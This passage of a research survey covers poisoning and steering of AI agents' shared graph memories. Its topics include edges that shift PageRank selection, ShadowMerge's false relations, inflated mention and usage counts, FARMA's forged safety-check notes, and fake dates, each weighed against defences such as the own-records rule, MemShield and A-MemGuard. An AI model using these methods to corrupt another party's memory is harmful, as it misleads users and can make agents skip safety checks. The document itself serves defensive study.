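where π(s) is the score of seed *s* before the attack. If *w* is the record the writer wants to promote and *m* is the lowest score in the top-*k*, the selection changes when

π(w) + κ > m

The edges must move more score than the gap between the promoted record and the last one selected. Fei and colleagues call this the flip condition. All its terms except *W* come from the graph before the attack.

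They illustrate it with a question that has five seeds. Four have a strength of 3 and a score of about 0.001 each, while the fifth is a hub with a strength of 20 and a score of 0.012. An edge of weight 1 takes a quarter of what leaves each small seed and 1/21 of what leaves the hub:

κ = 0.5 · (4 · 0.001 / 4 + 0.012 / 21) ≈ 0.00079

The wrong record was 0.00076 short of the fifth and last place, so the condition predicts a change. When the experimenters added the edges, the wrong record took fifth place. The record with the answer stayed first, so this change might not have affected the agent's reply.

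Heavier edges soon stop helping the attacker, because they cannot move more score than the seeds have. In this example, κ could never exceed 0.5 · 0.016 = 0.008. But most seeds have few edges, so even a light edge takes a large share of a seed's score. On four HippoRAG2 graphs, six edges with a weight of at most 1 changed the selection on 32% to 50% of the queries that used the walk. The attacker did not need to know the ranking, because the promoted record was the first wrong passage that shared a word with the question.

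Fei and colleagues also tested whether the condition predicts the effects of an attack. They built a fifth graph and recorded their predictions before attacking it. For edges of weight 1, they predicted that the selection would change on 34.2% of queries, and it changed on 35.5%. The predicted ratio of score gained to score needed ranked the queries with an AUC of 0.99, meaning that if one query whose selection changed is paired with one whose selection did not, the first has the higher ratio in 99% of pairs. At larger weights the predictions were up to 5.3 percentage points too low, partly because the formula leaves out score that returns to the promoted record along the new edges. A memory's operator could use the same calculation to find vulnerable queries before an attack.

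Most of these experiments added edges directly to the graph, but HippoRAG2 accepts only text. The researchers therefore also wrote one short passage per seed and let the system extract the edges. On 36.5% of 200 questions, the selection changed even though it included none of the attacker's passages. Passages of the same form about unrelated subjects changed nothing.

These rates overstate the harm, because a changed selection often leaves the answer the same. The text-only attack turned 8 of 140 correct answers wrong. In a test with money transfers, added edges misdirected 22 of the 499 transfers that the agent got right without them. In a memory shared with a compromised agent, they misdirected 14 of 132. The rate was higher on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each combine several facts, with 19.8% of correct answers becoming wrong.

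An attacker who only wants to suppress an answer needs to know very little. In one variant, the experimenters connected the seeds to an entity that the correct record mentions, yet the share of questions with a correct record in the top five fell from about 59% to 47%. The extra score spread over all the records connected to that entity, and the records next to the seeds lost the score they had been receiving.

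### Whose links a writer controls

A web spammer chooses the links on its own pages, so a farm can redirect only the score that those pages receive. Hopcroft and Sheldon proved a precise version of this for a related score, the probability that a walk reaches a page before its first jump. A page cannot change its own score by changing its links, and its total influence on other pages' scores is at most that score divided by α.

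This limit depends on an assumption in Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's 2005 model that a spammer can reach only a limited number of accessible pages and add one link to each. Fei and colleagues point out that this assumption does not hold for graph memories. Any writer can attach edges to the entities where another party's query begins, so in the model's terms, every entity in a shared memory is an accessible page.

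The difference comes partly from the direction of the links. A web page that links to a newspaper gets no score from it, because the newspaper does not link back. In the graphs that Fei and colleagues analyse, the walk can cross an edge both ways. A passage that mentions toner therefore receives some of the score that flows out of the "toner" node, as if the newspaper had linked back. Some memory systems also let writers add connections without any text. Graphiti accepts a fact linking two entities, and a reference memory server for the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting agents to tools) lets every connected agent create relations.

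Personalized PageRank resists spam on the web because a spammer can't add links on the trusted page where the walk starts. It doesn't resist spam in a shared memory, where the walk starts at ordinary words such as "toner" and every writer can add edges to those words.

### Counting only edges that touch a writer's own records

The own-records rule, a defence proposed by Fei and colleagues, restores the web's limit. A walk run for one party counts an edge added by another party only if the edge touches one of the second party's own records. In the office's walk, an edge between "toner" and Birch's own message would count, but an edge between "toner" and "branch office" that the system extracted from the same message would not. The memory still stores everything, and the office can treat a trusted writer's edges as its own.

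Filtering edges is not enough for HippoRAG2, which also starts part of its walk at passages that resemble the question. A writer who adds such passages gains starting points, much as a link farm gains random jumps. Hopcroft and Sheldon showed that new identities help an attacker only by collecting such jumps. The full rule therefore has two more parts. First, another party's passage keeps the score it earns for matching the question but cannot pass it on to neighbouring records. Second, when the system divides an entity's starting weight among the passages that mention it, it leaves out passages from untrusted writers.

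These additions make a large difference. Fei and colleagues tested an attacker who wrote 20 passages for each seed, and counted how often the selection changed even though none of those passages was shown. This happened on 26.5% of queries with no defence, 62.0% when they filtered only the edges, and 8.0% under the full rule. They designed the two additions after watching this kind of attack on a separate set of questions, so an attacker using a different method might still succeed.

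They also proved a limit on what a writer can do by adding edges. Let *a* and *a′* be the scores that the writer's own connected records hold before and after the change, leaving out score that starts at the writer's records. Then the scores of everyone else's records change by at most

(2 / α) · (a + a′)

in total. With α = 0.5 the factor is 4. A writer whose records receive no score from the walk can change nothing, but the limit does not rule out small changes. It would allow a gap of 0.00076 to close once *a* + *a′* reached 0.00019, which is about 0.02% of the walk. In the researchers' tests with attackers who knew the rule, scores typically changed by about 5% of what the formula allows.

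To measure the effect on retrieval, they used LoCoMo, a set of long conversations between two people. Each speaker took a turn as the attacker, and more than half of the 694 questions needed something the other speaker had said. The first column of figures below gives the average share of relevant records that reached the top five without an attack. The other two give the share of questions for which at least one relevant record stayed in the top five during an attack. Without an attack, that share is about 0.59.

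| Defence | No attack: relevant records found | Attack promotes a wrong record | Attack adds edges to the correct record's entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.501 | 0.472 |
| Refuse the other speaker's content | 0.215 | 0.317 | 0.317 |
| Keep the content but ignore all the other speaker's edges | 0.331 | 0.478 | 0.478 |
| Drop selected records within two steps of a suspect edge | 0.001 | 0.169 | 0.006 |
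| Own-records rule | 0.396 | 0.586 | 0.588 |

Refusing the other speaker's content stops the steering completely, but it also removes much of what the questions are about. A memory with this defense found the right record less often than an undefended memory did under attack. The own-records rule did no measurable harm here and kept nearly all the correct records in place. It added 0.04 to 0.05 seconds per query.

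The defence that drops records near suspect edges is a provenance gate, a filter based on where things came from. It did worse than no defence because the attacker chooses where the edges end. One end is usually a seed of the victim's question, and the records around that seed include the answer, so the gate drops the answer too. In the attack that promotes a wrong record, answer accuracy fell by 17.7 points with the gate and by 2.4 points with no defence. A narrower gate, which dropped only records that a suspect edge touched, recovered about half of what that attack had displaced but did nothing against edges that ended at entities.

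Other structural defences also worked poorly. Limiting each writer to a quarter of any entity's edge weight hardly helped against the attack that promotes a wrong record. Starting the walk only from the victim's own nodes, a defence modelled on TrustRank, reduced recall by 18 points.

The rule lowers recall in some memories. In tests on encyclopedia-style questions, a second writer supplied the first passage needed for each multi-step answer. The rule ignored some of the edges connecting the two writers' passages, and recall fell by up to 3.2 points.

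An attacker can also use the edges that the rule allows, connecting many of its own records to the victim's seeds so that they absorb most of the score leaving the seeds. The walk then moves mostly between the seeds and the attacker's records, and little score reaches anything else. Fei and colleagues call this silencing. In the LoCoMo memory, it could suppress the correct record on at most 9.7% of queries, and reaching that rate took thousands of records, more than the whole conversation contained. On three-quarters of the affected queries, one of the attacker's earlier messages also appeared in the top five, where an authorship check could detect it. No filter can prevent silencing while leaving the other writer's records fully connected to the entities they mention.

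The proof covers a single writer, so it does not extend to a party that writes under many Sybil identities. It also covers only PageRank. Fei and colleagues found that the rule worked with other selectors too, but they have no guarantee for those. The rule also requires the memory to record who wrote each edge. If the office's agent stores a summary of Birch's page as its own note, the rule will treat Birch's connections as the office's.

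### Exposed and closed selectors

Half of the ten selectors that Fei and colleagues examined are closed. They call the other half exposed, because new connections can bring a record into the pool of candidates or keep raising a candidate's score. They sorted the selectors by reading their code:

| System | Exposed | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG2 | Walk from the query's entities | Similarity ranking when no triple fits |
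| Graphiti | Mention count | Fused ranking; distance from the user |
| Mem0 | Search over relations | Vector similarity |
| Microsoft GraphRAG | Community summaries; relationship count | None examined |
| LightRAG | None examined | Texts attached to matching entities |

All ten behaved as classified when the researchers attacked them. Graphiti and Mem0 each have both kinds, so exposure depends on how the operator configures the memory as well as on the product.

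A selector can use a graph and still be closed to manipulation through added edges. Graphiti's distance ranking takes the facts whose text matches a query and favours those one step away from the user. On 392 of 430 questions, every matching fact was already one step away, so an attacker could not raise a fact's ranking by adding edges. Adding ten edges changed none of the 430 selections.

GraphRAG's relationship count has no such limit. GraphRAG ranks the texts about an entity by the number of relationships that cite them, then fills the model's input from the top of the ranking. Adding one relationship brought a wrong text into the input on 63% of queries.

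GraphRAG can also divide its entities into communities, groups whose members have many connections to one another, and answer from a summary of each group. Ordinary conversation can move an entity to another community, which changes the summary the agent reads. In one test, a speaker's remark that linked another speaker's Prius to a cabin moved the car from a community of 60 entities to one of three. When asked about the car, the agent then read the wrong summary. Across 60 targets, one such remark moved about a quarter, and three remarks moved half.

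The own-records rule returned all 60 to their original communities. But even without an attack, it reduced the share of questions for which the model was shown the right community from 84.5% to 71.0%. The loss in answer accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the model had answered only 10.7% of the questions correctly to begin with, so a large loss was hardly possible.

Any term that a writer can increase without limit therefore needs a cap. Suppose the last selected record scores 0.80 for its content, a rival scores 0.60, and each connection adds 0.01. Without a cap, 21 connections raise the rival to 0.81 and get it selected. If connections can add at most 0.10, the rival can't score above 0.70 and isn't selected. Fei and colleagues prove this in general for selectors that add a structural bonus to a content score. If content alone determines the candidates, new connections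 can change the selection only when the largest possible bonus is at least as big as the gap at the cutoff.

The cap must be small compared with the usual gaps. HippoRAG2's walk has a built-in limit, since edges cannot move more score than the seeds hold, but under the flip condition that limit is larger than the gap on 84% to 97% of queries in the four graphs. The candidate pool also needs protection. Mem0's relation search considers at most 100 relations connected to the entities in a query, and when an attacker added 100 or more relations to the same entity, the correct relation dropped out of the pool half the time.

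### Adding a false relation

A graph memory can also store false relations as easily as true ones. *ShadowMerge* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that adds a false relation with the same subject and type as a true one but a different value. If the memory contains (office, buys toner from, Alder), the attacker tries to add (office, buys toner from, Birch). The memory stores both without resolving the conflict, and a question about toner retrieves both.

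The attacker has an ordinary user account on an agent whose memory several users share, and sends it one message. For the attack to work, the system must extract the intended relation from the message, attach it to the right entity and retrieve it for another user's question. Stating the false claim directly often fails at one of these steps. In tests with Mem0 on medical questions, shopping and office tools, this succeeded 28.9% of the time, and the best earlier attack reached 43.5%. ShadowMerge words its message so that the relation is likely to survive all three steps, and it succeeded 93.8% of the time. The false relation ranked first in 91.6% of the cases where the memory retrieved it. The agent still completed 97.3% of unrelated tasks correctly, compared with 98.4% without an attack, so its general performance would not reveal the attack.

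Luo and colleagues also tried rewording incoming messages before the memory stored them. The attack's success rate stayed at 91.3% on a smaller sample, because the new wording usually expressed the same relation. With Graphiti in place of Mem0, the attack succeeded on 80% of office-tool queries. But all these memories were small. Most held only about 20 earlier interactions, and the agent read ten relations at a time, so the false relation had few others to compete with. The attack still succeeded 90% of the time with 40 earlier interactions, but that is little evidence of how it would perform on a memory with thousands of records.

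Unlike selection steering, ShadowMerge leaves evidence in the text that the model reads. A memory that records the author of every relation can trace the false relation to the attacker. The own-records rule would not keep that relation out, because it limits only a writer's influence on how other writers' content ranks and leaves the writer's own content available. A shared graph memory therefore needs to check the relations it retrieves as well as limit whose edges count.

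Luo and colleagues suggest that such a check should look for conflicting values, verify that the writer has authority over that kind of fact, and determine whether other users should see an unresolved conflict. They have not tested these ideas. In the toner example, the office manager could replace Alder with another supplier, but Birch could not.

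## Counts: repetition, popularity and claimed importance

When two records conflict, a memory system could favor the claim that more records support, the record that the agent has used more often, or the one that seems more important. A writer can raise all three signals without making the record any truer.

### Five copies of one claim

Suppose Birch wants the office's agent to believe that Alder has stopped selling toner. The agent's memory might hold this claim five times because the agent read one Birch page five times, because it read five websites that Birch owns, or because five unrelated customers of Alder mentioned it. The first case is repetition. The second looks like corroboration, because separate sources make the same claim. Only the third has independent sources, meaning that they would not all be wrong for the same reason.

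Suppose the office thinks there is a 10% chance that Alder has stopped selling toner, which is odds of 1 to 9. A customer would report this with a probability of 0.4 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false, so each independent report multiplies the odds by 4. One report raises them to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%, and five raise them to 1,024 to 9, or 99%. Birch would publish the claim whether or not it was true, so each of its pages multiplies the odds by 1, and five of them leave the probability at 10%.

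A simple count cannot tell these cases apart:

| Where the five records come from | Records | Named sources | Parties behind them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Birch page, read five times | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Five websites that Birch owns | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Five unrelated customers | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A memory can always count its records, and it can count named sources if it stores where each record came from. Filling in the last column requires knowing who controls the sources, and the records may not include that information.

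### Repetition and the mention count

Graphiti's optional mention count uses the first of these numbers. In the attack described earlier, one speaker pushed an answer out of the top ten by resubmitting other true facts, typically five. To see why so few can be enough, suppose 30 facts match a query about toner. Five of them have two mentions, and the rest, including the sentence about Alder, have one. If Birch resubmits five of the other single-mention facts, ten facts have two mentions and fill the top ten.

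Fei and colleagues found that the attack made 70% of the model's correct answers wrong, while harmless writes made only 2% wrong. They repeated the test with a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, which answered 67 questions correctly before the attack. It got 72% of those wrong after the attack and none wrong after harmless writes, so the damage is not limited to one model.

Their remedy applies the own-records rule to counts, so a mention affects the office's ranking only if it came from the office or from the fact's own author. With this change, the attack spoiled only one answer per model, and the change did no harm when there was no attack.

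The rule still lets Birch repeat claims it wrote, so a false claim about Alder could gather enough mentions to reach the top ten. The claim would still carry Birch's name, so a check on authorship could find it.

### Popularity and false clicks

Search engines can also learn from what people do with the results, as Google does from the time users spend on a page, but clicks are easy to fake. Click fraud is best known from advertising, where a company can click on a rival's advertisements to use up its budget, or a site owner can click on the advertisements on their own pages to earn more commission. To raise a page's ranking in ordinary search results, software or hired workers search for a phrase, click on the page and stay there for a while. Popularity also reinforces itself without any fraud, since people are more likely to click on results near the top.

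The equivalent in agent memory is a count of how often the agent has used a record. Such a count is reasonable in principle, because a fact that the agent keeps needing will probably be useful again. Potineni, Giri and colleagues (2026), in *EngramRAG*, describe a graph memory built around this idea. It ranks records partly by a random walk, and the chance that the walk starts at record *i* is

p(i) = θ · relevance share(i) + (1 − θ) · usage share(i)

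The relevance share is the record's similarity to the question, divided by the total for all records. The usage share does the same with the quantity

usage(i) = log(1 + n(i)) · e^(−μ · t(i))

where n(i) is the record's access count, t(i) is the time since its last access, and μ is 0.05. By default θ is 0.6, so 40% of the starting weight depends on past use, whatever the question is.

On LoCoMo's 1,982 questions, EngramRAG's top five records contained an average of 53.2% of the relevant records, compared with 38.3% for vector similarity and 48.7% for a keyword ranking. EngramRAG uses vector and keyword rankings as well as the usage signal, so the gain does not show how much the usage signal helps.

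An attacker can raise the access count without waiting for anyone to ask a question. When a new fact has a cosine similarity of more than about 0.95 with a stored one, EngramRAG adds one to the stored record's access count instead of storing the new fact separately. Birch could therefore make its claim look more popular by sending lightly reworded copies, since each would count as another use of the original.

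The logarithm limits what this achieves. Potineni and colleagues included it, along with the decay over time, to stop popular records from dominating the memory. A record's usage value doubles when its total accesses rise from one to three, quadruples at 15 and reaches eight times the original at 255, so flooding a single record soon brings little further gain. But an attacker can spread the copies across many records, since two more accesses double the value of any record that has had only one. The formula counts accesses regardless of who caused them.

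EngramRAG's edges have less protection. Their weight also rises when the agent retrieves the two connected records together:

weight = 0.4 · similarity + 0.4 · Σ e^(−λ · age) + 0.2 · type

The sum runs over the joint retrievals, and the last term depends on the kind of relation. One very recent joint retrieval adds almost 0.4, about as much as perfect similarity would, and three add almost 1.2. The formula has no logarithm, so only the decay limits the total. If the agent searches its memory before answering suppliers' emails, Birch could strengthen the connection between its own name and toner by emailing questions about both.

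These calculations show how far the signals can move, not how many answers an attack would change. Graphiti's mention count is a measured example of a related signal with neither a logarithm nor a decay. A similar remedy also seems possible, in which the office's memory would count only retrievals caused by its own staff's questions. Birch's emails would still get answers but would no longer affect later rankings. The memory would have to record who asked each question as well as who wrote each record.

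### Claimed importance

Search engines came to disregard the keywords meta tag. The page's author wrote it, and exaggerating in it cost nothing.

A writer can also influence the importance rating in *Generative Agents*, because the language model that assigns it works from the text the writer supplied. The writer can try to raise the rating with emphatic wording, but operators can tell the model to disregard that. False claims that would be important if true are harder to defend against. A notice that Alder has gone bankrupt matters more to a purchasing agent than a note about delivery times, and the model is right to rate it higher even if the notice is false, because the rating measures how much is at stake.

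Even a modest exaggeration can matter under that scoring rule. If the memory's ratings run from 1 to 10, three extra points add 3/9, or 0.33, to the total, which is a third of the range that relevance can contribute.

Categories can have the same weakness. EngramRAG sorts facts into types and uses a fixed value for each type, such as 0.8 for a preference and 0.2 for an episode, in determining how long to keep them. The base decay rate for a preference is a hundredth of the rate for an episode, and the system never deletes preferences. If the type depends on the wording, a writer can make a claim permanent by presenting it as the office's preference rather than a one-time event.

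An attacker's gain depends on how much wording can change the importance rating. An operator could measure this by having the model rate the same claim in several phrasings, including some from writers with an interest in the outcome. None of the ten selectors that Fei and colleagues classified adds an importance rating to its score, so most operators of the graph memories examined earlier have less reason to worry. In a memory that does use one, a user marking a fact as important would be better evidence than the fact's text, provided that other writers could not make the same mark.

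### Why counting sources is not enough

Counting sources instead of records deals with Birch's single page but not with its five websites. The websites are Sybil identities, which look independent but belong to one party. A better formula, such as one that gives more weight to sources that other sources endorse, might seem able to discount them.

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that a large class of formulas cannot do this. A reputation function takes a graph of who endorses whom and gives every party a score. Traupman, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, explains that such a function is symmetric if relabelling the parties leaves the scores unchanged. A count of endorsements is symmetric, and so is the original PageRank. Cheng and Friedman showed that no symmetric function is Sybil-proof, in the sense that no party can ever improve its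 rank by adding Sybils. (The result leaves aside trivial functions, such as one that gives everybody the same score.)

Duplicating the graph shows why. Suppose Alder has the highest score in a network of suppliers and customers, and Birch has a low one. Birch creates one Sybil for every party in the network and connects the Sybils exactly as the originals are connected. A symmetric function scores each party only by its position in the graph, so it must give Alder and its copy the same score. Birch controls the copy, and so ties for first place.

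The argument applies to any symmetric scoring function, so a more elaborate symmetric formula doesn't help. More copies make the tie more useful to an attacker. With 49 copies of the graph, 50 parties share the top score, and a selector that picks five of them at random includes the real Alder only 10% of the time.

Asymmetric functions avoid the problem by measuring reputation from a chosen starting point. If the office's scores start from the parties it endorses, the copied graph gets nothing, because no path leads to it. A common example is maximum flow, which treats each endorsement as a pipe with limited capacity and scores a party by the most that can flow to it from the office. Any flow that reaches a Sybil must pass through the endorsements that honest parties gave to Birch or its Sybils. If these endorsements have a total capacity of 2, no Sybil can score more than 2, however many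 Sybils there are and however strongly they endorse one another.

Maximum flow limits each Sybil's score, but Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that the Sybils' combined score can still grow without limit. With a capacity of 2, Birch can have 100 Sybils that score 2 each, or 200 in total. If Alder scores 5 and four other honest suppliers score 1 each, the top five will be Alder and four of Birch's Sybils. None of the Sybils outranks Alder, but together they push the other honest suppliers off the list. A rule for adding up votes therefore needs to divide a single flow among all the voters, so that the Sybils share 2 units however many Birch creates.

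Hopcroft and Sheldon consider Cheng and Friedman's standard very strong because it forbids any gain in rank, and they settle for limiting the gain. An attacker with enough Sybils can reach a score of almost 0.85 and push everyone else's towards zero if the random walk behind the score can start anywhere. Sybils bring no advantage if the walk starts only at known or trusted parties. The office then has to choose those parties by some means other than counting.

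### Removing copies

The simplest defence against repetition is to find near-duplicates and keep one of them. Graphiti and EngramRAG already recognize copies but reward them, since each copy raises a count. If a memory merged copies without counting them, Birch would gain nothing from having the agent read the same page five times.

Merging would do less about Birch's five websites, because they can word the same claim in five different ways. A looser threshold would catch more rewordings, but it would also start to merge records that disagree. "The office buys its toner from Alder" and "The office buys its toner from Birch" differ by one word, and their embeddings may be very close. During its periodic clean-up, EngramRAG merges entries with a similarity of at least 0.88 and favours those with more accesses and a higher PageRank. If it treated the two sentences as duplicates, it would favour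 the more popular one, and the memory would lose the evidence that they conflicted.

Merging can also destroy real evidence. If Alder's five unrelated customers all use the same short sentence, a memory that keeps one copy loses four independent reports. It would do better to keep one copy of the text and a list of everyone who supplied it. The ranking could then ignore repeated entries from the same source and still use those from different sources.

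### Checking records against each other

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different defence, which compares the records that a query retrieves. It addresses records that look harmless when examined alone and do damage only in a particular context. It also aims to stop errors from reinforcing themselves, as can happen when an agent stores the result of a bad decision and later treats it as a precedent.

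*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes the defence, which it uses for comparison. The system works out the line of reasoning that each retrieved record leads to, then scores how far each line diverges from the others. It removes the records behind the outliers and stores what went wrong as a lesson for later decisions. The method needs at least two records, and the version that *MemForm* (2026) adapted for a benchmark skipped the check when there was only one.

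The method assumes that most retrieved records are sound. An attacker who can write several records can make that assumption false, as Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues showed in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026). Their attack, FARMA, adds forged notes to an agent's record of its own reasoning. Three notes falsely record a safety check as completed in earlier steps. Ten more rounds of notes cite the earlier ones as precedent, so the forgeries agree with one another.

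They ran 50 trials on each of three agents and counted a success only when the agent behaved safely with an empty memory and unsafely after the attack:

| Agent | No defence | A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Imports health records | 100% | 100% |
| Answers questions | 52% | 46% |
| Shops online | 48% | 38% |

The health-record result was the same for three models and for a more expensive version of A-MemGuard that uses a language model as judge. For the other two agents, the reductions were three and five trials out of 50, which could easily be chance. Karamchandani and colleagues suggest that these agents resisted better because they had other evidence, such as retrieved passages or product listings. The health-record agent had only its memory when it decided whether to check the data.

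The attacker in these tests could write directly to the memory and label its notes as the agent's own verified work, which Birch could not do through a web page. An attacker needs less access than that to forge records that agree with one another. In Karunanidhi's experiment, the model received three false exchanges on each question, often alongside a single piece of genuine evidence. A vote among those records would have favored the false answer.

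*MemIncept* shows that the records don't have to repeat each other. It uses ordinary-looking queries to create records that steer the agent only in combination and are hard for both automated filters and human inspectors to flag.

Consensus checks can also remove the truth when nobody is repeating anything, because a true fact, such as where the office's toner comes from, may appear in only one record. Fei and colleagues ran the original A-MemGuard software on 42 cases in which another speaker had made Graphiti treat a true fact as out of date. The consensus check prevented none of the 42 wrong answers, partly because it doesn't suit this attack, which leaves no false record among those retrieved. But when they gave A-MemGuard the same 42 cases without the attack, it spoiled nine correct answers by treating the record that contained the answer as an outlier and discarding it.

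Karamchandani and colleagues also built their own defence, SENTINEL, which checks the notes themselves for signs of forgery, such as stock phrases or a mismatch between the number of precedents a note claims and the number in the store. SENTINEL cut FARMA's success rate to 0% for the health-record and shopping agents and 6% for the question-answering agent, and rejected none of 326 genuine notes. However, the researchers compiled the list of phrases from FARMA's templates. When they let an attacker who knew the patterns paraphrase the notes, SENTINEL gave no significant protection. The low rates therefore show mainly that it recognizes the templates it was built for.

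### Looking at who wrote what, and when

A group of planted records may leave traces in its metadata that don't appear in its text. The detector in Deshmukh and Das's *MemShield* uses the metadata of a retrieved batch to check whether the same writers contributed several of the records, whether the records arrived in a burst, and whether they came from the same context. These checks need no language model. The detector flags clear cases immediately, passes clean batches, and sends only borderline ones to a language model to judge.

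The tests covered four language models, three retrieval methods, four datasets and 12 attacks. The median share of attacks detected rose from 30% to 100%, with 67.8% fewer calls to the judge. When the judge examined records one by one, it caught nothing with Mistral-7B and 31% with the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. The metadata detector caught at least 93% with each model.

MemShield also limits how often the judge raises false alarms. The operator first runs it on *N* batches known to be clean, and sets the threshold so that only a chosen fraction α of clean batches should exceed it. The expected false-alarm rate is then at most

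α + 1 / (N + 1)

which was about 0.082 in these tests, or 82 false alarms in every thousand clean batches. This guarantee holds for any language model, but it depends on future clean batches resembling those used to set the threshold. A memory that gains a new group of users or a new data source may need recalibration.

Repeated readings of one Birch page are easy to detect this way because the source is the same. Readings of five different Birch websites are harder to detect. If the agent reads them months apart during different tasks, the records have no writer, time or context in common unless somebody has noted that Birch owns all five. Spreading out the writes takes Birch time and money, much as link spammers had to accept a lower score to disguise a regular farm, but it takes little of either if the memory needs only a handful of records.

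Honest writers can look coordinated, too. If Alder really stopped selling toner, its customers would probably all mention it in the same week and in similar words, perhaps because they had received the same letter. An operator who deletes every suspicious batch of records would lose this news just when the office needed it. Having the agent ask Alder before it changes the order would be safer.

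## Freshness: date manipulation and memories that expire others

Search engines and agent memories both favor newer information, often for good reason. A writer can exploit this by making a claim look newer than it is, or by getting the agent's memory to treat someone else's record as out of date.

### Changing the date instead of the page

When users expect news, search engines judge a page's freshness by signals such as its timestamps and how often it changes. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) points out that most updates to web pages are minor, such as a corrected typo, but still reset the "Last updated on" date.

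Birch could change one comma in a 2021 guide to toner suppliers and print today's date at the top. If Birch does this to rank higher, it is spam under the 2005 definition, because the guide is no more useful than before. A search engine that crawled the guide last month can compare the two copies, but an agent reading it for the first time has only the printed date to judge its age.

### How dates sway language models

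Some memory systems use a language model to choose among candidate records, and the model reads any dates in the text. Fang and colleagues tested whether dates alone change such choices. They had seven language models rank 100 passages for each of 129 queries from two standard test collections. They then put an invented publication date in front of every passage and had the models rank the passages again. They dated the 100th passage January 1, 2025, and each higher passage one year earlier than the one below it, so the top passage appeared to be from 1926.

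In a second test, the researchers asked four of the models to choose the more relevant of two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. They then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked again.

| Model | Top ten became newer by (2021 / 2022 collection) | Choices reversed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.2 / 3.0 years | Not tested |
| GPT-4 | 1.3 / 1.9 years | Not tested |
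| GPT-4o | 1.3 / 1.4 years | Not tested |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.9 / 4.8 years | 25.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.8 / 2.2 years | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0 / 2.8 years | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.8 / 1.5 years | 8.9% |

Neighbouring passages were a year apart, so a shift of 4.8 years means the new top ten came from an average of 4.8 places further down the list. The largest move by a single passage was 95 places.

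The ranking test probably overstates the effect. The original top ten had the ten oldest dates, so any reshuffling would have made it look newer, even if the model had ignored the dates. Fang and colleagues compared the dated passages only with undated ones. A run with the same date on every passage would have shown how much reshuffling to expect. The paired test is better evidence, but it also lacks this control, and any change to the text might flip some near-ties. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and the larger ones were generally steadier, so current models may be less susceptible.

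### Four times that a memory can confuse

"Recent" can refer to several different times. Suppose Birch publishes a page dated December 1 that claims Alder stopped selling toner in November. The office's agent stores the claim on December 3 and retrieves it on December 10.

| Time | In the example | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| When the event happened | November, if it happened at all | Nobody can change it, but the memory has only Birch's word for it |
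| The date on the page | December 1 | Birch |
| When the memory stored the record | December 3 | The memory's clock, though Birch can influence when the agent reads the page |
| When the agent last retrieved the record | December 10 | Anyone whose question or message makes the agent search its memory |

Database designers have long distinguished between when a fact is true ("valid time") and when the database records it ("transaction time"). *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) traces this distinction to a 1985 classification. Agent memories are less consistent. The selector in *Generative Agents* measures recency from the last retrieval, while other systems use the document's own date or the order in which records arrive.

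### A decay of 0.5% an hour

At the decay rate in *Generative Agents*, a record's recency halves about every 138 hours (ln 2 / −ln 0.995), or just under six days. After 30 days without a retrieval, it is down to 0.03.

Suppose the agent last retrieved the Alder record 30 days ago, and a new record from Birch fits the toner question less well. If both have the same importance, only relevance and recency matter. Before the selector rescales them, the scores are:

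| Record | Relevance | Recency | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, last retrieved 30 days ago | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| Birch, stored just now | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.60 |

Even a new record with no relevance at all would score 1.00 and rank above Alder's.

Birch's advantage fades if the agent retrieves neither record. The difference in recency starts at 0.97 and shrinks by 0.5% an hour, so after about ten days it drops below 0.30, Alder's lead in relevance. But if someone asks about toner before then and only Birch's record makes the top-*k*, its recency returns to 1 while Alder's keeps falling, which gives Birch another ten days. In an office that asks about toner every week, Birch's record could stay ahead indefinitely. If both records make the top-*k*, both recency values return to 1, and Alder's record ranks higher next time because it is more relevant.

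Rescaling can magnify small differences in age. If the agent has retrieved every record within the past day, recency scores range only from 0.89 to 1.00. The selector stretches them to the full range from 0 to 1, so a one-day difference can affect a record's ranking as much as the difference between the least and most relevant records.

Giving recency less weight limits the problem. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, uses

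score = 0.7 · similarity + 0.3 · 0.5^(age in days / 14)

If the Alder record is 30 days old, it scores 0.70 and Birch's new record scores 0.72. Birch's record ranks higher for only about two days, and retrieving it doesn't reset its age.

But this formula takes a document's age from its own timestamp, which the writer may control. In Grofsky's evaluation, age is measured back from the newest timestamp in the collection, so one document dated a year in the future would make every other document count as at least a year old and reduce its recency to almost zero. A memory system can prevent this by measuring age from its own clock and rejecting future dates.

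### Whether planted records fade

Decay might seem to protect a memory by letting planted records sink over time. Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, tested whether an attack weakens as a conversation continues. Their attacker changes the pixels of a picture too slightly for a person to notice, so that the agent remembers it as showing something else. They asked about the picture immediately, after three more conversation turns, or after six, using two memory systems with GPT-4o-mini:

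| Turns after the picture | NGMemory: attack succeeded | UniversalRAG: attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 65% |
| 3 | 55% | 45% |
| 6 | 50% | 75% |

The agent retrieved the planted record in 95% to 100% of cases, whatever the delay. Bouzidi and colleagues report that attacks on UniversalRAG became steadily more successful as the delay grew, but with the altered pictures the success rate fell before it rose. The percentages are all multiples of five, which would fit about 20 questions per setting, so a few answers could account for the differences.

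They conclude that defenders can't rely on recency decay. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because neither memory, as they describe it, lowers a record's score with age. Six turns is also a very short time. If those six turns took an hour, the decay in *Generative Agents* would lower a record's recency score by only 0.5%.

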